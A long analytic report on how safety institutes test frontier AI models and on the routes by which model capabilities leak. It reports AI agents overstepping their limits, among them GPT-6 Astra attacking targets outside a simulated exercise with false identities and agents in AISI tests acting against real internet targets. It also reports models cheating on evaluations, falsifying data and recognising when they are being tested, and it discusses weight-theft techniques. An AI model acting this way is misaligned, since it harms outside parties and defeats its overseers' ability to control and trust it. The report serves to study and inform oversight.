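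In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as exceptionally good at finding security vulnerabilities. AISI had early access to the model, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, involving industrial equipment.

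AISI's test made it easier to believe Anthropic's earlier claim that the model was dangerous in this way. A company may have commercial reasons to call its own product too powerful for general release, and Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read the British test as independent support for Anthropic's claim. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

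An outside institute can also compare rival companies' models on the same private tests. A few weeks later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 71.4% of the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Two competitors had reached about the same level within weeks of each other, which neither could easily have established alone.

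These tests are less precise than their decimal scores suggest. The two reports give different scores for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, 73% and 68.6%, a larger difference than the one between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The network attack results are even less precise, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large between their results would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had done that before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An assessment of one version can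 therefore go out of date within about a month.

Repeated tests of several companies' models also show how quickly abilities are improving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A government preparing its own networks may find the trend more useful than a precise score for any one model.

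Allied governments can produce such evidence together. The American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. In 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks, according to AISI. Both institutes could get white-box access to Kimi K3 by downloading it, without the developer's permission, so the main secrets they risked revealing to each other were their own tests.

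AISI has also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. This is one of the few direct estimates of closed models' lead, although it covers only cyber tasks.

### Finding what a developer had not shown

A test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes closer to a discovery. AISI placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model took malicious action against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases it created false identities and tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out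 using the internet, the model took malicious action against outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI could also read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, which showed that it often considered the limits of the exercise and went beyond them anyway. The model asked the user for permission in most runs, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A tester who saw only the model's actions might have attributed them to a misunderstanding.

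All of this still counts as black-box access, so the finding agrees with the experiments on planted behaviours. Generous black-box access can reveal a good deal, and much of its value comes from removing the parts of a product that hide the underlying model.

OpenAI already knew that its agents could behave this way, because some of its earlier models had taken part in an attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July. It had also tested Astra on simulated versions of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concluded that the new model was better aligned.

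AISI, by contrast, found unsanctioned attacks of this type more often in Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra rate is well above the 12% in the system card, presumably because the scenarios or counting methods differed. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, since everyday coding seldom resembles a hacking exercise that has gone badly. But someone who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have expected these attacks to become less common. OpenAI's account of the British test mentions no earlier finding by an American body.

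Stating a clearer rule about the internet made the behaviour about thirty times rarer, and anyone who gives the model a similar task can do the same. However, the model often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. AISI began further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

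The British tests supported OpenAI on other points. The testers found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. Their results also suggested that the length of task Astra could complete without writing out its reasoning had grown about tenfold, which fits OpenAI's worry that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor its models.

The clearest published examples of developers fixing flaws that outside testers found date from 2025. Anthropic said that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day. OpenAI's case shows that a domestic institute can find such flaws too. The gain from adding a foreign institute therefore depends on how different its skills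 and tests are. Both accounts come from the developers, who have little reason to publicise a warning they ignored.

### Learning how to test

Institutes have learned about their own methods from testing unreleased models, partly through failures. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. Over four days, some of the agents acted against real targets on the live internet. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action in its technical report and knew of no resulting harm, according to passages that Willison quotes. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted attack.

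Agents targeted real people and organisations in ten of the runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Neither was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. This risk of special access is separate from leakage, because the test could endanger outsiders without any secret reaching Britain.

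AISI responded by tightening its rules on internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. It also began to review its tests so that containment would not depend on a model's restraint, as SecurityBrief UK reported. The Astra test, whose results OpenAI published in early September, took place entirely in simulation. AISI had based it on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. The institute's own mishap was presumably one of these cases, and if so, that failure helped it find a flaw in the next model.

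AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a shortcut. Models appeared more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so an institute with a small budget may underestimate them. In an experiment published in April 2026, an agent inside AISI's test environment worked out which organisation it was in and reconstructed some of AISI's research activities. Foreign partners can learn from these findings without seeing anyone's model, although the one about computing power could also help a rival.

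The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which safety institutes from several countries work together, focuses mainly on testing methods. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, it tried out ways of testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. In February 2026 the network set out where its members agreed about evaluation and which questions remained open, and it returned to the subject at a meeting in Seoul that July. This work would be best judged by whether two institutes that test the same model now reach the same answer more often than before. The number of flaws repaired would be a poor measure, because the purpose was not to fix particular models.

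### Days, runs and depth

Apollo Research also had three days to test Astra before its release, with fast access to the model and its written reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples from the same set of tests, depending on how long it could think, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness of possible testing and so little time, it could tell little from the low rates about whether the model was well aligned.

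Rare behaviour calls for many runs. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the number of runs *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. Astra's attacks under the vaguer instructions would take about 24 runs to find. Under the stricter instructions they would take about 750, and the falsified data would take about 1,760. No view of the weights replaces those runs unless the testers already know what to look for, because a long task can go wrong in countless ways. What they need is time, computing power and a developer that doesn't limit how fast they can query the model.

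More runs would not have settled Apollo's other problem, however, because repeating a test that the model recognises doesn't show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Access to internals might help, since activations could show whether a model treats a situation as a test even when it doesn't write that it does. The probes in the sandbagging game raised many false alarms, so such readings call for some caution, but testers may never be able to answer this question from outputs alone.

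Deeper access also takes longer to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of some white-box tools was too long and noisy for their agent to use until they had filtered it in several stages. Three days of access to a model's internals may therefore be of little use to testers. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change considerably during a long test, so the version the testers know well may not be the one the public gets.

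The sandbagging game gives a rough idea of what testers might accomplish in three weeks. Its blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 on each. Four people working for three weeks on a single model would have 480 person-hours, ten times as many. That might be enough to check the alarms that the blue team had to trust, though a frontier model is much larger and stranger than the models in the game.

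No field test has had a control group. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have found if it had spent the same weeks on the same question, or what AISI would have found with more or less access. AISI's access, time, skill and budget all change from one model to the next, so comparing its results across models can't separate their effects. Its record also has gaps it didn't choose. For example, Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to it before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

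A developer could fill much of this gap with one unreleased model and two comparable teams. Both would have the same three weeks and computing budget, but one would see only the model's outputs and the other would also see its internals. The developer could plant a few flaws beforehand to score the teams against known answers, then check any other problems either team reported. Two teams would be too few for firm conclusions, but several institutes could repeat the exercise with different models and pool the results.

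## How capabilities leak, and how much each route carries

In such an experiment, a foreign rival might copy the developer's model weights, work out facts about the model from its outputs, train another model on those outputs, or learn the developer's methods from its staff. These routes carry very different amounts of data, and a precaution against one can be useless against another.

### Copying the weights

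How hard it is to steal weights depends on who is trying. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
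| 3 | Criminal syndicate or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

A disloyal employee has far less than a million dollars to spend, but belongs in the third class because defending against insiders takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate. RAND also lists 38 ways of reaching the weights, including access the organisation has approved, which presumably covers a foreign tester. If the tester's institute held its own copy of the weights, the state agencies in the last two rows would have a second place to break into.

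The weights' main natural protection is their size. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 9 days over a connection of 10 megabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The table compares the weights with other things that might leave a developer's computers.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
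|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 9 days | 93 days |
| The same weights, heavily compressed | 144 GB | 32 hours | 13 days |
| 10,000 test transcripts of 100,000 words each | 6 GB | 80 minutes | 13 hours |
| One page of text | 3 KB | Under 0.01 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |

A slow theft gives the defender more time to notice. If the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief has a 91% chance of finishing a 9-day transfer undetected but only a 39% chance of finishing one that takes 93 days.

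This is why some developers limit how much data can leave their data centres. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB can get out, a thief can't take more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* described such limits, which the company called preliminary, among more than 100 security controls. Anthropic designed the controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, who correspond roughly to RAND's third class.

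Compression weakens the defence. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model to 1.15 bits per weight. After some further training, its accuracy on a general knowledge test had fallen by only 1.6%. If the trillion-weight model could be compressed as much with as little loss, a cap designed for its full weights would be about seven times too loose. Whether it could is uncertain, because the tested model had only 1.5 billion weights, although the study also found signs that larger models are easier to compress.

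Customers create another difficulty because the service has to send data to them too. Brown and colleagues assume that an ordinary user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, or roughly 30 KB. A service with 100 million users would then send out 3,000 GB a day, enough for three copies of the model in the table. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing text more tightly so that developers can set stricter limits. It also suggests having the most capable model answer only very short questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full reply to the customer.

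An unreleased model that only a few testers can reach is much easier to protect this way. A cap of 10 GB over three weeks would leave room for all 10,000 transcripts in the table, but for only 1% of the full weights or 7% of the compressed ones. White-box access can require a much higher cap, because activations take up a lot of space. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte activations per token. Saving all of them takes 2 MB per token, so a 1,000-token document produces 2 GB and five such documents use up the whole allowance. An institute that wants to take activations home would need a cap high enough to let the weights out as well, but it could keep the lower cap if it analysed the activations on the developer's machines and took home only its conclusions.

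### Inferring secrets from outputs

A tester can learn something about a model's weights without access to them. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that describes an attack on commercial models.

Carlini's team recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This also revealed the models' widths, the number of activations that pass from one layer to the next (1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage). The team found the width of the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder.

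The attack doesn't yield much, although its low price is alarming. In a model with a trillion weights, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer holds a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total, which isn't enough to run the model. The width helps a competitor estimate the model's size and running cost, which is commercially useful but doesn't explain how the developer trained it. A safety institute that uses log-probabilities to measure rare answers may gain much more from them than an attacker would. Most developers could probably accept that trade-off, as long as they realise that giving an institute full log-probabilities undoes some of the protection they added to their public interfaces.

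### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation transfers far more capability, and a company can do it with ordinary customer accounts. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic κατηγορεί κινεζικά εργαστήρια για κλοπή δεδομένων* (2026). When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax quickly switched half its traffic to it. Anthropic said it had linked the Moonshot campaign to senior staff by matching request details to the staff's public profiles.

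OpenAI made a similar accusation to American lawmakers that month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). The White House made one too in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

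The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September 2026 in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The alleged targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

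China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that companies around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength. Distillation is widely used, as the Commerce Ministry said, but that doesn't answer the allegation that the companies used false accounts to get around a ban on Chinese customers.

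Outsiders can't easily check either side's account. Anthropic has the best view of its own traffic, but it also has a commercial interest and used its findings to argue for strict controls on chip exports to China. The counts also vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports 151 million training queries for Alibaba alone, more than nine times Anthropic's February total for three other companies. Even a precise count would not show how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out in October that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

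### How much ability distillation transfers

Alibaba trained its Qwen2 models on about 7 trillion tokens. If a company extracted 10 billion tokens from Claude, it would have 0.14% as much text, far too little to teach a model language and general knowledge. The company would still have to train a capable model itself, but it could use distillation to copy the later stage of training, in which a model learns to reason through problems, write software and use tools. Anthropic said the three laboratories had concentrated on these same abilities.

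At that stage, a small amount of text can make a large difference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own much larger R1 model. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47.0%, the second 72.6% and R1 79.8%. Training on the examples thus closed more than three quarters of the gap between the first copy and R1. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would be over four times as many as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

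But DeepSeek had two advantages over anyone distilling Claude. It could generate exactly the examples it wanted, and it had R1's full written reasoning. American developers often hide or summarise such reasoning, which probably explains why the September advisory described attempts to extract it. A mathematics competition is also a narrow test with clear answers. Brown and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to copy a model's abilities through queries alone, and say the results usually fall well short of the original. Distillation may therefore transfer particular skills well without reproducing the whole model.

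Distillation also requires a model to copy, so on its own it gives a follower no way to pass the leader. But a company can distil one skill and improve on it, or spend the money it saved on its own research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim on the day of the advisory, that Chinese companies distilling American models "can never get ahead of us", is therefore too strong.

A safety institute's test results could serve as distillation data if someone stole them. AISI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour under two sets of instructions used 999 runs, and a long run contains many exchanges. At 150 exchanges per run, the total would be about 150,000, which is far fewer than 16 million but as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The transcripts would also include many examples of hacking and written reasoning from a model with its cyber classifiers switched off, which no customer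 can buy. An institute should probably guard its transcripts almost as carefully as a developer guards its model.

Defences against distillation could also interfere with safety testing. The agencies advised American companies to look for unusual usage and switch suspected attackers to less capable models, but admitted that this could affect legitimate users, according to dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026). A foreign institute that sends thousands of automated queries about dangerous subjects looks much like an attacker. If the developer's system secretly switched it to a weaker model, the institute might report that the more capable model was safe. This risk is greater for testers who buy ordinary access, as many independent researchers do, than for those who have arranged an account with the developer.

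### Why one page can be worth more than terabytes

Stolen weights soon go out of date, but a training method can improve every model a rival builds afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as its example. Anyone who learned of the method before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made each of their later models much more useful.

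Such ideas can be very short. The residual connection, which Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published in 2015, fits in one short equation. No limit on outgoing data could stop an idea like this from leaking, because a page of text leaves a data centre in a fraction of a second at 1 megabit a second, and someone could also memorise it and carry it out without using the network.

The same RAND report gives a way to estimate what an idea is worth. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A single secret method that halves it again is therefore worth about eight months of the whole field's progress in methods. Such a method could matter more than a copy of any current model to a developer with too few chips, and export controls have left Chinese developers short of the best ones. DeepSeek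 said the final training run for one of its models cost $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research, and analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

A training method is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A British government tester who overhears one can't do much with it at work, but could do a good deal with it after taking a job at a competing developer.

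The 20 experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about people. They thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees and careless errors such as exposed passwords. They also worried about researchers saying too much in casual conversation, at conferences or at parties. These are judgements about what could happen rather than counts of past leaks, and they come from one workshop in San Francisco, so they may reflect the worries of a particular community. They fit the earlier cases, in which Loral and Hughes passed on know-how by explaining things and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory trained people who later built Chinese AI companies.

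The best-documented criminal case in AI also involved an insider. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, but he took no model weights. He did not need to break in because his job gave him access to the files. The verdict did not establish how much the trade secrets would have helped a Chinese developer.

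Hiring is harder to assess because most of it is legal. A researcher who changes employers is not allowed to take files but will still remember which experiments failed. Cases reach court only when someone kept documents or broke a contract, so most of the knowledge that moves this way probably never appears in court cases. Some of it moves between American companies before it reaches a foreign one, and strict limits on contact with foreign testers would not slow that first step.

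### How many months a leak can save

Lead time limits how much a leak by any route can be worth, and measurements suggest that this limit is fairly low. AISI estimated the lead on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* described China in September as "slightly behind" at the cutting edge.

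On these figures, stealing a complete copy of a leading model's weights would save the thief about half a year, and learning the model's width might save no time. This counts in favour of cooperation, because most of what leaks loses its value within months, while the benefit of a test that reveals a serious flaw shared by every developer lasts as long as people use such models.

The measured gap may be too low a ceiling, though, because the followers may already have had help. If distillation has saved Chinese developers three months, a measured gap of four to seven months would have been seven to ten without it. It would then be circular to argue that leaks hardly matter because the gap is small. The estimates also start from a model's public release, but a foreign institute may see the model weeks or months earlier, and the ceiling for a leak at that stage is higher by the same amount.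 Finally, the ceiling applies to abilities that a follower would reach anyway, and may not hold for an unusual idea that nobody else would have found for years.

A more fundamental objection is that AI may soon progress much more in a month than it does now. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber abilities, a six-month lead means the leader's model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower's. If AI systems took over much of AI research and the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. A leak that erased those six months would then deprive the leader of a much larger advantage in capability.

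A rival that stole the weights of an automated researcher could use the model to speed up its own research, so the theft would change its rate of progress as well as its current position. But the rival would need enough chips to run thousands of copies, and faster progress would make any stolen model out of date sooner. Which effect is larger depends mostly on computing power, and for a country with plenty of it, half a year could be decisive.

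The objection is a good reason to keep the weights and training methods of such a system from rivals, and perhaps from allies with weak security. But it gives little reason to withhold a warning that the system sabotages its overseers' work, because a rival gains no research ability from hearing it.

### Leaks by people with permission

Two well-known leaks of model weights came through people whom the developer or its customer had trusted. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND counts one of these as a definite case, and the other as an arguable case, of a developer permanently losing control of a leading model.

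Neither case was a safety collaboration between countries, but Meta's comes close because Meta gave outside researchers access for study. In both cases, the recipients had their own copy of the weights. Anthropic's published list of what it gave the British and American institutes does not include weights, so the same thing could not have happened through the access it describes.

The other cases in this section involved an employee and customer accounts, not a safety institute. That is mildly reassuring, but a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that institutes don't leak. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most ambitious state attacks they knew about had never become public. State-backed intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill would also be reluctant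 to publicize a leak, and if a tester mentioned a training method to a friend, no log would record it.

Some invented numbers show how little the silence proves. Suppose that safety institutes have carried out 50 close collaborations with developers, that each had a 5% chance of leaking something important, and that the public hears about one leak in ten. There would probably have been two or three leaks by now. Yet the chance that the public would have heard of none is

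(1 − 0.05 × 0.1)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.78.

An observer who sees no reports of leaks should therefore be only slightly more confident that nothing has leaked. Developers could detect leaks better by planting a different harmless marker in the material they give each institute and watching for it elsewhere. Brown and colleagues found that a similar method, a hidden watermark in the weights, needed few resources and was fairly hard to remove. Markers would not detect an idea passed on in conversation, but they could show whether files or weights had come from a particular institute.

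## Ways to let outsiders inspect a model without copying it

A hidden marker can show where a leak came from, but only after it has happened. Developers can prevent some leaks by controlling what outside testers see, where they see it and what they can take away. The protection they need depends on how much they agree to show.

### What counts as appropriate access

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Signing is optional, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But from 2 August 2026, the European Commission has enforcement powers that include requesting access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

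A developer can meet the code's standard of "appropriate" access through "best practice" (what developers already accept as good), "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but the code doesn't specify what any of these involves. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap by defining three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, and matching each to one of the code's standards. Each level combines what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have.

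| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without safety training, written reasoning and filters switched off | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal |
| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data, the system prompt, how the safeguards work | Adds how the developer ran its own tests and set the model up | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports |
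| Business days | At least 20 | At least 20 | More than 20 |
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A release that depends on the result |

AL1 gives testers more than its official description, "minimal information", suggests. They would learn how the model's filters are designed and how well they work. AL2 adds nothing about training data because Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had disclosed more than AL1 requires.

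Even AL1 requires more time than developers have usually given, so "best practice" here refers to the code's standard rather than what developers do. A safety institute that asked for three weeks would not meet any of the three levels, even if it saw all of the model's internals.

A developer can partly make up for limits on one kind of access by giving more of another. If it is reluctant to share documents, it can give testers deeper access to the model while saying little about how the model was built. If testers have only a short time, it can provide log-probabilities, which let them get steadier results from fewer samples. But a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor that testers could find in the activations, and a large set of internal reports is little use to testers who have no time to read it.

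The levels are one group's interpretation of a text that can be interpreted in other ways. Charnock and colleagues also consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks, whereas Hurel and colleagues rated read-only access to internals as a primary route to model theft. The two groups are partly assessing different kinds of access, since AL2 includes log-probabilities but not activations or weights. The safety of deeper access also depends on how the developer provides it.

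### Testing through an interface

With structured access, outsiders study a model through a controlled interface while the weights stay with the developer. A tester might ask the developer's server to fine-tune a copy of the model on 500 examples, or to report the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. The server checks that the tester's account has permission, carries out the request, returns the result and logs the request. The account closes automatically when the testing period ends.

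API access is the best-tested of the protective designs, because ordinary customers use a simple version of it every day. Developers have also used APIs to offer fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how a model chooses its words, which covers most of the model access in AL2. They would probably have to build new tools for AL3, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may lack the time or the experienced staff to do it.

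An interface can let testers use a model's internals without receiving a copy of them. The server could run linear probes like those in the sandbagging game and return only their scores. If one layer of a large model has 10,000 activations for each token, the tester receives one number instead of 10,000.

But a tester could recover the rest by running many probes. Each probe gives one equation, in which the tester knows the multipliers but not the activations. After 10,000 different probes of the same token, the tester has as many equations as unknowns and can solve for every activation. The developer therefore has to limit how many probes anyone can run on the same text, just as the designers of the nuclear information barrier had to limit repeated questions.

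A remote interface prevents testers from copying the weights directly, unless someone breaks into the server behind it. Testers can still distill the model by training another one on its answers, and full log-probabilities can reveal the model's width. They also remember what they discover, including any method that got past the safeguards. However, remote testers learn less about how the developer trains its models than people who work alongside its engineers.

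This design protects the developer much better than it protects the tester. The developer can read every question, which is a problem when the questions are secret. The tester also can't be sure which model is answering. A developer that wanted a good result could send the questions to a safer version, and the tester might not be able to tell from the replies.

### Testing on the developer's premises

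A developer can instead invite the testers in. It checks their backgrounds, gives them temporary accounts on its own computers and keeps their personal devices off its network. They read sensitive documents in a review room, perhaps with an escort, and the developer looks over their notes before they leave. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors in finance and medicine routinely work under such rules. In 1988, the Soviet and American teams accepted similar rules when they measured each other's nuclear explosions.

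Testers who work on site can analyse activations that would be too large and too revealing to send abroad. They can also ask an engineer why a result looks odd and get an answer the same afternoon. The drawback is mostly the staff time needed on both sides, and visits can run over. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, visited OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

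That delay should concern a foreign institute whose testers have to fly home on a fixed date. Testers on site still see only what the host shows them, and they may need most of the visit to find out that something is missing.

On-site rules make it hard to copy weights, training data or thousands of transcripts, which also makes distillation hard. But they can't stop a tester from remembering a training method. If anything, the visit makes that leak more likely, because testers spend more time with the people who know such methods. The institute also has to run its secret tests on the developer's machines, where the developer could copy them.

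### Hiding the model and the test from each other

A secure enclave could solve that last problem, because it is a protected part of the chip that not even the computer's owner is supposed to be able to read. A British institute could use one to test an American model with secret questions in five steps.

1. The institute and the developer agree on a program that will load the model, ask it the questions, grade the answers and release only the final scores. Both sides read the program's code to make sure that it does nothing else.
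2. The chip starts the program inside the enclave and produces a signed fingerprint of it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the institute does the same with its questions. Only the program inside the enclave gets the keys.
4. The program runs the test.
5. Both sides receive the scores, and the enclave erases everything else.

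The institute never has the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. If only scores are released, nobody gets transcripts they could use for distillation. The institute's staff learn almost nothing they could remember and later pass to a competitor, so this design limits that risk better than any form of human inspection.

The slowdown from encryption can be small. In a 2024 benchmark, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. But Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties to a test still have to be online at the same time, and they expect that enclaves will have to become less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. As of January 2026, they knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model, with or without an enclave.

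The security depends on the chip, which is easier to attack with physical access to the computer. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to read secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the machine. If the test runs in the developer's data centre, the developer has that access and could in principle read the institute's questions. If it runs in the institute's building, the weights are at risk. The two sides could put the machine in a third party's building and seal it, but then both have to trust the third party.

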